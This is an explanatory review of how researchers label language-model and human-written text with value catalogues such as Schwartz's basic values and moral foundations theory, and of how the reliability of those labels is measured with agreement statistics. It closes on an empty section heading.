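# Human value taxonomies as labels for language model behaviour: reliability, coverage and cultural stability

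## What a value label claims and how agreement on it is measured

Value labelling means attaching the names of values, such as "benevolence", "fairness" or "honesty", to pieces of text. Social scientists and computational linguists have long labelled texts that people write, such as speeches, news articles and social media posts. Researchers now also label the output of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The labels are a compact way to describe which considerations a model's advice, refusals and choice of emphasis favour. Researchers count the labels over many responses and report which values a model tends to express, such as honesty or respect for authority, so the report can only be as accurate as the labels.

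Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their job does not suit their skills, and it replies, "You could suggest a new version of your role to your manager, or use the time to learn something you will want later." Someone labelling this reply with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values might choose self-direction, since the advice is to take charge of the situation, and perhaps achievement. The same person would probably attach no label if they used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds such as care and loyalty. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), in which the AI company Anthropic built a list of values from conversations with its model Claude, gives the labels "personal agency" and "professional growth" for advice of this kind. The wording of the reply and the other labels are illustrations.

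Each of these lists is a value catalogue, a fixed set of value names used as labels. Schwartz's is a theory of what motivates people. It has ten basic values, or nineteen in a refined version, including security, tradition, power and benevolence. Schwartz arranged them in a circle according to which motives are compatible and which conflict. The theory concerns people's priorities in life, so using it to label a chatbot's reply extends it from people to texts and from humans to machines.

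Moral foundations theory is narrower. It covers the kinds of concern on which people base moral judgements, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) illustrates each with the sort of post people write online. Its example for authority is "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation", and its example for fairness is a demand for equal access to healthcare. The language models in the study labelled such texts by answering true or false for each foundation separately, so a text could carry several foundations or none.

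Researchers build a transcript-derived catalogue by naming the values they find in a model's conversations and then grouping the names. Huang and colleagues' list, which a Claude model extracted from Claude's conversations, has 3,307 entries. They range from "helpfulness" to "filial piety", and some are very similar, such as "accuracy", "precision" and "technical precision".

### What the label is about

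A value label is a value name attached to a text, with the claim that the text expresses or acts on that value. A text can do one without the other. Huang and colleagues ran their method on a public conversation in which a user asked for a shorter product title for an online shop and the model answered "Artificial Fruit Cream Pudding Cake Mousse Cup Ornaments". Their main prompt, which covers values that a model demonstrates through its choices, produced four labels: "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". A stricter prompt, limited to values that the model states outright, produced none. Two studies that both report "the values of a model" can therefore differ this much even if no labeller makes a mistake.

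Under either reading, the label describes a text and does not show that the model holds the value. Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that appears to influence a response. They judge this from the finished response, not from the process inside the model that led to it. For example, when a model writes a prayer because a user wants one, "religious devotion" is a fair description of what guides the prayer's content, but they doubt that the model "holds" this value, to the extent that it holds any. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of work that applies psychological measurement to language models. By a model's values or personality, they mean systematic patterns in its responses, and they make no claim about a psychological state behind them.

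The same limit applies to a value profile, which summarises how often or how strongly a model's responses carry each label. A profile high in "transparency" describes responses to a particular set of requests.

### Labels and questionnaires

Many studies of model values use no labels. They give the model a questionnaire written for people, with statements to rate on a scale, and average the ratings according to the questionnaire's scoring rules. The model picks the number itself, so no one has to interpret its answer. Ye and colleagues note that such structured tests scale easily and that their scoring is objective and automatic. However, the model may have seen the questionnaire during training. It may also favour an option because of its position in the list, or tend to give high ratings whatever the statement says.

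Labelling starts with the model's free responses. Ye and colleagues group the methods for scoring these responses into three types. A program can count words from a value dictionary, which takes little computation but misses nuance. A model labeller, meaning a language model prompted or trained to assign value labels, can read the text. People can also label the text themselves. Free responses are closer to how people use chatbots, but they are harder to standardise and score, and every score depends on an interpretation of the text.

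Some studies combine questionnaires with labelling. In ValueBench, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues describe, researchers turned questionnaire items into requests for advice and then examined the advice. This is still labelling, because a labeller must decide what the advice expresses. A model's questionnaire answers and its free responses often disagree, so a result from one method cannot simply replace a result from the other.

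### Four tests of a label

How much weight a value label can bear depends on inter-rater agreement, coverage, stability across languages and cultures, and validity.

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which labellers working independently give the same text the same label. For the career advice above, two labellers agree if the second, using the same definitions and not knowing the first's choice, also chooses self-direction.

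Coverage is the share of value-relevant behaviour for which a catalogue has a fitting label. The moral foundations had no fitting label for the career advice. That is a gap if the study's aim is to describe a model's values in general, but not if the aim is to find moral language.

Stability concerns whether a label keeps its meaning when the language of the text or the background of the labeller changes. It requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that an instrument measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. If Korean and American labellers attach "respect" to different kinds of reply, a comparison of how often a model shows respect in the two languages will mix differences between the replies with differences between the labellers. Ye and colleagues add that a construct such as "values" may not mean the same thing for a language model as for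 a person, and that researchers have to test whether it does rather than assume it.

A label is valid if it tracks what it names. If labellers mark "honesty" wherever a reply contains a phrase like "to be frank", their label tracks wording rather than honesty. Discovering this would take evidence from outside the labelling, such as whether the model whose replies get the label also tells users things they do not want to hear.

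Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure, and researchers often report it as though it settled the others. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a survey of agreement statistics, Artstein and Poesio argue that agreement is a prerequisite. If labellers are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the catalogue does not suit the material, and in both cases the labels are a poor guide to what is in the text. This argument assumes that a text has one right label, which some researchers deny where values are concerned. Artstein and Poesio also point out that consistent labellers can all be wrong, just as two witnesses who share a prejudice may give the same false account.

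*Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with thermometers. A mercury thermometer whose readings vary by a tenth of a degree is more reliable than an infrared one whose readings vary by four tenths. Reliability in this sense is only consistency, so the mercury thermometer would be just as reliable if a misprinted scale made it always read two degrees too high.

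The kind of consistency an agreement score measures depends on how researchers obtained it. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability (one labeller repeats the work and gets the same result), replicability (different labellers get the same result from the same written instructions) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Trusted standards are rare, so in practice the most researchers can hope to show is replicability, which requires labellers to work without conferring. If a team recruits close acquaintances, lets them discuss hard cases or settles doubts by consensus, agreement goes up, but the higher score no longer indicates how well a new group of labellers would agree. Running one model labeller twice over the same responses tests stability but not replicability.

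### The scores

The simplest score is raw agreement (A), the fraction of texts on which two labellers made the same choice. Its weakness is that some agreement happens by chance, and how much depends on the number of categories and how often the labellers use each.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let E be the agreement one would expect if the two labellers made their choices independently, each using the label as often as they in fact did. Then

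kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. Perfect agreement therefore gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For a single label that each labeller either applies or does not, E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the share of texts to which the first labeller applies the label and q is the share for the second.

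PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, keeps the same fraction but sets chance agreement at one half, however often the labellers use the label. With two categories the formula shrinks to

PABAK = 2A − 1

PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale. With two categories, it equals an older coefficient called S, which Artstein and Poesio describe as assuming that labellers choosing at random would use all categories equally often.

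The choice between these scores matters little for common labels, but it can determine whether a catalogue looks excellent or useless when labels are rare. For example, two labellers might read the same 1,000 responses and decide whether each one expresses a value such as "humility".

| | Second labeller applies it | Second labeller does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller applies it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
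| First labeller does not | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They made the same choice for 5 + 965 responses, so raw agreement is 97%. Each applied the label to 2% of the responses, so E = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. PABAK is 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94.

These figures are all calculated correctly. Raw agreement and PABAK are high because the labellers agree that 965 responses show no humility, and those make up nearly the whole sample. Kappa is low because, when one labeller applied the label, the other usually did not. Artstein and Poesio show that for a rare label, kappa is close to the share of texts marked by one labeller that the other also marked, which here is 5 out of 20.

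Researchers disagree about which figure is fairer. Critics of kappa object that two people can make the same decision almost every time, and mostly the right one, yet receive a score that suggests they were guessing. Artstein and Poesio accept that this happens but defend the low score. They argue that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and that where one category is very common, people can agree almost perfectly without doing so. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to S on similar grounds, since rarely used categories inflate it. They also criticise kappa because it takes each labeller's own habits as the baseline, which they say can reward two labellers for using the categories with different frequencies. That criticism does not apply to the example, where the two labellers use the label equally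 often.

The case for kappa, or a similar measure, seems stronger for value labels. A value profile consists of the labels that labellers applied, so it matters whether another labeller would apply them too. In the example, both labellers would report that 2% of the responses express humility. Their profiles would look identical, but they agree on only five of the 35 responses that at least one of them marked.

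Two textbook cases show how far the scores can differ. *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching text on medical tests, describes two radiologists who read the same 200 X-rays. Each calls five abnormal, but they never pick the same one, and their raw agreement is still 95%. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text, works through 94 cases in which both categories are common.

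| Case | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare value label, 1,000 responses | 97% | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Rare finding on 200 X-rays | 95% | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| Two common categories, 94 cases | 91.5% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The third pair of raters has the lowest raw agreement and the lowest PABAK of the three pairs, but by far the highest kappa. The radiologists, who never both called the same X-ray abnormal, have a kappa slightly below chance level.

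Most labels in a long catalogue are rare. Three quarters of the values in Huang and colleagues' list occur less than 0.04% of the time, so a sample of 1,000 responses would contain, on average, less than one instance of any one of them. Kappa is unstable at such low frequencies. If the two labellers above had agreed on seven cases of humility instead of five, with each still marking 20, raw agreement would rise from 97.0% to 97.4% and kappa from 0.23 to 0.34. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that each category should occur often enough in the test sample to yield at least five agreements by chance. For a label that each labeller applies to 2% of the texts, that requires 12,500 texts.

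Klaus Krippendorff devised the coefficient alpha to handle a wider range of data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing data. For two labellers and a yes-or-no label, it is usually close to kappa, and in the humility example it is about 0.235.

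Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, which suits labels that come in degrees. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha for these ratings is 0.76 when smaller differences count as smaller disagreements, and 0.48 when every mismatch counts the same. Krippendorff also supplies a distance measure for categories arranged in a circle, which a researcher could use to treat confusion between neighbouring Schwartz values as minor. Artstein and Poesio warn that each choice of distance gives a different alpha for the same labels, so the number means little unless a paper states which distance it used.

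Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic common in questionnaire research, is easy to confuse with this one. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that it measures how consistently judges rate a set of items and is insensitive to how much they agree. A high Cronbach's alpha for a model's questionnaire answers is not evidence about value labels.

Studies that score values by strength often use Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the texts from weakest to strongest by each labeller's scores and compares the two orders. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. Because only order counts, a labeller who scores every text exactly one point higher than a colleague has a correlation of 1 with that colleague, even though they never give the same score. Researchers can also rank the values by their totals in each labeller's profile and correlate the two rankings.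 These totals can match even when the labellers applied the values to different texts.

Different kinds of agreement figures cannot be compared directly across studies. Skorski and Landowska use PABAK to report agreement between people labelling human-written text. Adding 1 to a PABAK score and halving the result gives raw agreement, but converting it to kappa requires knowing how often each person used the label. Huang and colleagues measured reviewers' approval of a model's labels rather than agreement between labellers. Six reviewers checked the labels that a Claude model had extracted from 80 conversations, and the labels matched the reviewers' judgement in 98.8% of cases. The reviewers could already see the labels, so this figure does not show whether they would have chosen the same ones unprompted. Huang and colleagues name the lack of an inter-rater test as a limitation of the study.

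### How much agreement is enough

The usual thresholds come from content analysis, a branch of communication research that codes texts systematically. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff suggested that an alpha above 0.8 indicates good reliability and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta's influential 1996 article introduced the rule to computational linguistics, where, according to Artstein and Poesio, researchers came to treat it as a target. Krippendorff had described the lower threshold very cautiously. By 2004 he considered 0.8 the minimum for any serious purpose, and he called even that "a pretty low standard". The lower threshold is still used. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, an online teaching text, gives 0.667 as Krippendorff's cut-off and judges its own example, at 0.634, too low.

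Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, that calls a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate and one between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial. A score of 0.65 is therefore substantial on this scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under the stricter standard. Artstein and Poesio concede that deciding what level of agreement is adequate for a given purpose is still "little more than a black art".

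Neither scale was designed for raw agreement or PABAK. The humility label's PABAK of 0.94 would pass the strictest of these thresholds, but its alpha would fail all of Krippendorff's. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it irrelevant whether a score is significantly better than chance, because anyone relying on the labels needs to know how far agreement on them falls short of perfect.

Artstein, in a chapter on annotation agreement, argues that overall coefficients can mask differences between labels, between labellers, and between easy and difficult texts. He recommends using agreement studies to find those differences as well as to accept or reject a scheme. A catalogue's average agreement may exceed 0.8 because of a few frequent and obvious labels, so a study that draws a conclusion about humility needs the agreement score for that label.

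## Labelling text with Schwartz's basic values

In 1992, Schwartz published a theory intended to identify the basic values that people in every society recognise and to explain how those values guide attitudes and decisions. He defines a value as a goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in the life of a person or group. For example, someone who values safety may want better lighting in their street, but that wish is too specific to be a value itself. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from attitudes and norms because attitudes and norms usually concern particular actions, objects or situations.

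Schwartz derived the ten values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, is on the list because people cannot get along or hold a group together unless they restrain impulses that might hurt others. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first.

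| Broad group | Basic value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
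| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
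| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

A value's place on the circle depends on which other values people can pursue in the same act. Defying authority goes against conformity but fits self-direction and stimulation. Pursuing personal success can get in the way of helping others, so achievement lies across the circle from benevolence. Of the four broad groups of values, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side.

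The last column comes from a later revision. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values. They tested the division with a 57-item questionnaire completed by 6,059 people in ten countries. In their analysis, the nineteen values were distinguishable and fell in largely the predicted order. Researchers can use all nineteen, merge them back into ten, or work with the four groups.

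### Why neighbouring values blur

In the 1992 chapter, Schwartz described the circle as a continuum of motives and called his division of it "arbitrary". A later article he co-wrote compares the circle to the continuum of colours. Two people who see a colour in the same way may still disagree about where blue ends and green begins, and the theory gives no reason to expect labellers to agree more about the boundary between benevolence and universalism.

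Neighbouring values also tend to differ in details that a short text leaves out. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that tradition and conformity both mean putting social expectations above oneself. The expectations come from people such as parents, teachers or bosses in conformity, and from religious and cultural customs in tradition. Benevolence and conformity both lead people to cooperate, but benevolent people do so because they have internalised a concern for others, while conforming people want to avoid unpleasant consequences. A sentence about someone who helps a colleague move house may not show which of these motives they had.

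The same blurring affects questionnaires. Schwartz and his co-authors wrote in 2012 that the ten values have "fuzzy boundaries", so some questions about one value inevitably also measure neighbouring values. *Toward refining the theory of basic human values* reports that statistical tests often cannot clearly separate certain neighbours, such as power and achievement. A questionnaire can partly make up for this by asking several questions about each value and combining the answers, but someone labelling a single sentence has only that sentence to go on.

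Schwartz designed the theory to compare people's priorities. In *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), he proposes value questions for the European Social Survey, a survey of public attitudes, and argues that researchers need a way to measure the broad motives behind attitudes in many areas of life. In the 2012 questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. Researchers use the ratings to work out which values matter most to each respondent. The order of a person's values is important because most actions serve some values at the expense of others, and Schwartz holds that these trade-offs guide what people do.

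A single text rarely shows a trade-off between values. A chatbot that advises a user to lock the door expresses security, but the advice doesn't show whether the chatbot would put security above freedom or pleasure if they conflicted. A high count of security labels may mean only that users often ask about safety.

The evidence for the circle also comes from questionnaires. People who rate tradition highly tend to rate conformity highly too, and researchers have found the overall pattern in samples from more than 80 countries. This pattern in people's ratings does not imply that the two values appear together in the same sentences.

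### A test on 1,000 Russian texts

If motives blend into each other around the circle, labelling mistakes should mostly confuse neighbouring values and seldom opposite ones. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The texts were written by people, not models, and most come from collections of messages that are on sensitive topics or considered inappropriate. In one text labelled self-direction, the writer insists that people have to study and gain knowledge by themselves.

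Two language models assigned the reference label for each text. Twelve people then checked the labels, using a guide that defined each value and gave examples. Two of the twelve read each text independently, and each had to choose one of the ten values.

The two readers chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. With ten values in roughly equal use, chance agreement is about 10%, so kappa is (0.624 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.58. Rare labels can make kappa much lower than raw agreement, but that problem does not arise here because the researchers balanced the values. Kappa is still below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667.

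The readers agreed with the models' labels more often than with each other. An individual reader's choice matched the reference label 78.1% of the time (kappa 0.76). At least one reader chose the reference label for 950 texts, and both did for 611. The two readers agreed with each other on 624 texts, so they both chose the same alternative to the reference label on only 13. The reference labels are therefore reasonable readings, but for more than a third of the texts, at least one of the two trained readers thought another value was more prominent.

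These counts are almost exactly what we would expect if each reader disagreed with the reference label on a random 22% of the texts, since both would then confirm the label on 0.78 × 0.78, or 61%, of them. If the disagreement came from a small group of ambiguous texts on which both readers rejected the reference label, there would be more texts where both confirmed the label and more where neither did. The disagreement in this set seems to be spread thinly over most of the texts.

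The texts were also unusually clear. Chetvergov and colleagues had ValueLlama, a language model specialised in recognising values, label 70,649 candidate texts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of them, and could answer that no value was present. The researchers kept only the 14,516 texts for which both models chose the same value, 34% of those labelled by both. From these they took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, limiting how many could come from one source.

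GPT-4.1-mini answered "none" for about 19% of the 43,165 texts. On the rest, the two models chose the same value only about 41% of the time. They agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled power but on 19% of those it had labelled stimulation. The selection removed every text on which the models differed, so people and models probably scored much higher on the final set than they would on ordinary writing. The final task also had no "none" option, so it did not test whether labellers agree that a value is present.

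Chetvergov and colleagues gave the 1,000 texts to 21 language models and dropped one model from the main analysis because it often failed to return a usable answer. The models they name are small, with freely available weights, such as Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-27B, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. Each model saw the names of the ten values without definitions and ranked the three that fitted best. On average, the first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the top three included it 89.2% of the time. Three random picks would include the reference label 30% of the time.

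The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched 85.9% of the reference labels, more than the human readers did. This is weak evidence that it identifies the values more accurately than they do, because the labels came from other language models and Gemma may label text in some of the same ways.

Ambiguity explains few of the models' errors. The models' average rose only from 68.3% to 70.6% on the 611 texts where both readers had confirmed the reference label. Most of their mistakes were on texts that people could label consistently, at least when they had a guide.

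The models' errors followed the circular order of Schwartz's values. Of 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% fell on a value next to the right one and 6.4% on an opposite value. Some models overuse certain labels, which could produce near misses by chance, so the researchers reshuffled each model's wrong labels 10,000 times for comparison. In the reshuffled data, 24.4% of errors fell on neighbouring values and 10.8% on opposite ones. When a model wrongly chose a neighbouring value, the right one was its second or third choice in 87.5% of cases, compared with 47.2% for errors further away. The models often identified the general kind of motive but chose the wrong one of two neighbouring values.

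### Confusions that run one way

If labellers mistake one value for another equally often in both directions, the totals for the two values hardly change. Confusions between stimulation and hedonism are nearly balanced in this way, but several other common confusions run almost entirely in one direction.

| Reference label | Models' label | How often | The reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
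| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The models underused universalism more than any other value. It was the reference label for 10% of the texts but only 5.8% of the models' first choices. When the models chose universalism, they were right 83% of the time, but they missed more than half of the universalism texts. They also underused tradition, which made up 6.7% of first choices. A researcher who used these models to label a set of speeches would underestimate concern for justice and equality and overestimate personal kindness, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

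To find out why, Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts on which at least half the models had made the same common mistake. In 23 of them, the models had treated concern for everyone as care for particular people. In another 11, they had labelled a text about following a rule as security instead of conformity, because the rule brings safety. In eight, they had treated following an inherited custom as simple obedience. Schwartz uses these details, who benefits and whose expectations a person follows, to tell neighbouring values apart.

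The models shared these weaknesses, but their error rates differed greatly. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families, so a correction developed for one model cannot be assumed to work for another, even a related one.

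GLM-4.7-Flash labelled 41% of the achievement texts as self-direction, although the two values are not adjacent in Schwartz's circle of values. A model could also confuse them when labelling the previous section's career advice, to learn something the user will want later. In 2012, Schwartz and his co-authors limited achievement to success in other people's eyes and placed the freedom to cultivate one's own abilities under self-direction. The advice therefore fits self-direction if the user wants the skill itself, and achievement if they want the promotion it might bring.

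Merging the ten values into the four broad groups removes errors within a group, such as confusing universalism with benevolence (both self-transcendence) or security with conformity or tradition (all conservation). The models put 82.0% of the texts in the right group. But 55.5% of their errors on the ten values crossed a group boundary, so merging does not remove them.

Many of these errors offset each other. The models labelled some achievement texts as self-direction, which reduced self-enhancement's share, but they also labelled some security texts as power, which increased it. The net change was only 0.14 percentage points. The models overstated openness to change by 4.9 points, and understated conservation by 3.0 and self-transcendence by 1.8. These figures pool 20 models with different error patterns, so the shift could be much larger in a study that uses a single model.

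### Arguments and political texts

Researchers had been labelling texts with Schwartz values for some years before the Russian study. ValueEval, a competition for programs that detect values in text, began with short arguments for or against a policy. Crowd workers labelled these arguments by choosing from 54 statements based on survey questions, rather than from the names of the values. Choosing "Have life accepted as is", for example, counted as humility. The statements were grouped into twenty categories, made up of Schwartz's nineteen refined values plus objectivity.

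*Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Fang, Fang and Nguyen, 2023) describes the 2023 round, which had 8,865 arguments in its main set. One argument, that austerity will reduce a country's deficit, is labelled with both personal and societal security. Some categories were far more common than others, with universalism–concern applied to 47.6% of the arguments and hedonism to about 3.4%.

The organisers scored programs by F1, which combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The best entry scored 0.82 for protecting nature and 0.76 for personal security, but only 0.32 for humility and 0.25 for hedonism. Its average over the twenty categories was 0.55. On 279 arguments from Islamic religious texts, the best average was 0.36. These scores measure how well programs reproduced the crowd workers' labels, but not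 how often the workers agreed with each other, so a low score for humility could be due to the program or to unreliable labels.

Fang and colleagues raised a standard program's average score from 0.39 to 0.45 by training it on definitions of the values. The models in the Russian study might also have done better with definitions, since they had only the values' names.

Short arguments are convenient to label because each one gives a reason for something. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) covers longer political texts in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. Its corpus has 2,648 texts (2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos) containing 74,231 sentences, again all written by people. The leaders of the language teams chose articles that seemed likely to express values, because much ordinary news does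 not.

The project recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values. They marked each passage that expressed a value, chose one or more of the nineteen refined values for it, and recorded whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained. A politician who promises safer streets and one who warns of rising crime both invoke security, but only the first presents it as attained. Training included graded practice sentences and a speech that everyone labelled. During annotation, team leaders met every week to settle difficult cases and update the instructions.

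Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486 for the nineteen values and 0.546 after the researchers merged them into ten. Despite the annotators' expertise and training, both figures are below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff suggests for tentative conclusions. Schwartz and his colleagues had narrowed the values partly to reduce overlap between the questions used to measure them, but the finer division gave annotators more boundaries to disagree about.

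When merging the values, Scharfbillig and colleagues chose to count humility as part of conformity, whereas Schwartz's earlier questionnaires had measured it as part of tradition. Two studies that both report the "ten basic values" may therefore label the same sentence differently, even if their labellers agree on what it expresses.

Agreement varied widely by language. Alpha for the ten values was 0.70 in Greek and 0.69 in French, but 0.41 in English and 0.37 in German. All the teams had the same training and instructions, but the texts and the teams themselves differed between languages. Each team also met every two weeks to discuss hard cases and its own agreement scores, so the alphas are an imperfect test of replicability.

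The researchers calculated alpha only for passages that two annotators had both marked, with at least half of the words in common, so the scores also leave out cases where one annotator saw a value in a sentence and the other saw none. Annotators who marked the same passage could still differ over its point. One passage was about getting more qualified drivers so that children can travel to school safely. One annotator labelled it universalism–concern and the other societal security, which are not neighbours on the circle.

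Expert curators later resolved the disagreements. The published corpus contains their decisions, but the alphas apply to the labels before curation. Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that the moderate scores partly reflect the interpretive nature of the task. They may well be right, but a user of the labels still faces the same uncertainty about any single passage.

The corpus offers partial evidence on whether the circle applies to sentences as well as people. Some opposites rarely appeared together, as the theory suggests. But tradition appeared with hedonism 2.4 times as often as expected from their overall frequencies, apparently because of passages about festivals and national celebrations. Tradition and conformity, which share a wedge of the circle, appeared together only a third as often as expected. This may be because the instructions led annotators and curators to choose mostly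 one dominant value per sentence, so choosing one of two similar values usually excluded the other. Co-occurrence in such data is therefore a poor test of whether two values are close in meaning.

Totals over many texts look more dependable than single labels. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared party manifestos using a program trained on the corpus. Conservative parties scored highest on tradition, ecological parties on protecting nature, and liberal parties on self-direction and achievement. They call this tentative support for the labels' validity. This pattern would be expected if much of the disagreement is random and averages out, and if the differences between parties are large. Errors in one direction, such as labelling universalism as benevolence, could easily hide smaller differences, such as those between two versions of a chatbot.

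### From human writing to model responses

The Russian texts, the ValueEval arguments and the political corpus contain no chatbot replies, so their scores do not measure how well people agree when labelling a model's responses with Schwartz values. Replies are probably harder to label. The Russian readers chose one value for a short text, while a reply to a request for advice often offers several options that serve different values. It is also less clear whose value the label describes, for example when a model writes a prayer because a user wants one. Chetvergov and colleagues note that their labels do not record who holds the value in a text.

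Models that can label text with values already exist. One is ValueLlama, which helped to select the Russian texts and comes from a project to measure human and AI values from free text. Its labels had low agreement with GPT-4.1-mini's on the wider pool of Russian messages, so it should be checked on the replies before its labels are relied on. For this check, at least two people would need to label a sample of the replies independently, with definitions in front of them and the option of choosing several values or none.

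## Labelling text with moral foundations

Labelling text with moral foundations is a narrower task than labelling it with Schwartz values. Labellers look only for moral concerns, usually of five kinds, and can mark each kind separately. They do not have to choose between adjacent values such as benevolence and universalism, a choice that caused much of the confusion over the Russian texts. However, they must decide whether a text expresses a moral concern at all, and they often disagree about that.

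### The theory and its revisions

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the five foundations in 2004. They compared earlier accounts of morality from anthropology, psychology and the study of primates, including an early version of Schwartz's theory, and picked out concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. Graham, Haidt and colleagues compare the foundations to taste in *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013). The tongue has five kinds of receptor, yet cuisines differ enormously. Similarly, they argue, people start life prepared to learn several kinds of moral concern, and each culture develops some more than others.

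| Foundation | Opposite pole | Problem it helped our ancestors solve | Related virtues | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Protecting children | Kindness | Individualising |
| Fairness | Cheating | Gaining from two-way cooperation | Justice, trustworthiness | Individualising |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Forming cohesive groups | Patriotism, self-sacrifice | Binding |
| Authority | Subversion | Getting on within hierarchies | Obedience, deference | Binding |
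| Sanctity | Degradation | Avoiding disease | Chastity, piety, cleanliness | Binding |

The individualising foundations (care and fairness) protect individuals, while the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) protect groups, institutions and traditions. In the surveys that Graham and colleagues review, people across the political spectrum value care and fairness highly, liberals slightly more than conservatives. The more conservative people are, the more they value loyalty, authority and sanctity. A profile with few binding labels can therefore look politically liberal, even if the labels are scarce only because of the topics sampled.

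Moral foundations theory is about intuitions, meaning quick, automatic reactions of approval or disapproval. It holds that people mostly reason after such a reaction, to justify it. A written post may contain only the justification, and a chatbot's reply may have no intuition behind it.

Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, and a labeller marks a text as care both when it praises kindness and when it condemns cruelty. Many studies merge the virtue and vice into one label, which hides the direction of the judgement. In one of Skorski and Landowska's examples, a post suggests that the French president should dispose of "the Algerian dictator". Claude marked the post as authority/subversion because it challenges political authority. A high count for authority can therefore come from texts that defend authority, texts that attack it, or both.

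The founders never regarded five foundations as the final number. In 2007 they offered 1,000 dollars to anyone who could show that a foundation was missing or redundant. Nobody won the full prize, but the founders paid 500 dollars each for proposals about liberty and oppression, about waste and inefficiency, and about ownership. Haidt later suggested liberty as a sixth foundation. The group also considered honesty, because people asked what they felt guilty about mentioned dishonesty most often.

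Fairness also needed attention because, as group member Ravi Iyer pointed out, the group's questionnaires measured equality but not equity, the idea that rewards should match contributions. People who want equal shares may be moved by care for those with less, a motive that people who object to free-riders may not share.

Other critics think even five foundations are too many. Kurt Gray and his co-authors argue that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. Graham and colleagues reply that this stretches "harm" to cover anything people consider wrong, and that it cannot explain why feelings of disgust make moral judgements harsher. The dispute affects labelling because, if implied harm is enough for a care label, labellers can justify one for almost any moral text.

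### From word lists to labelled corpora

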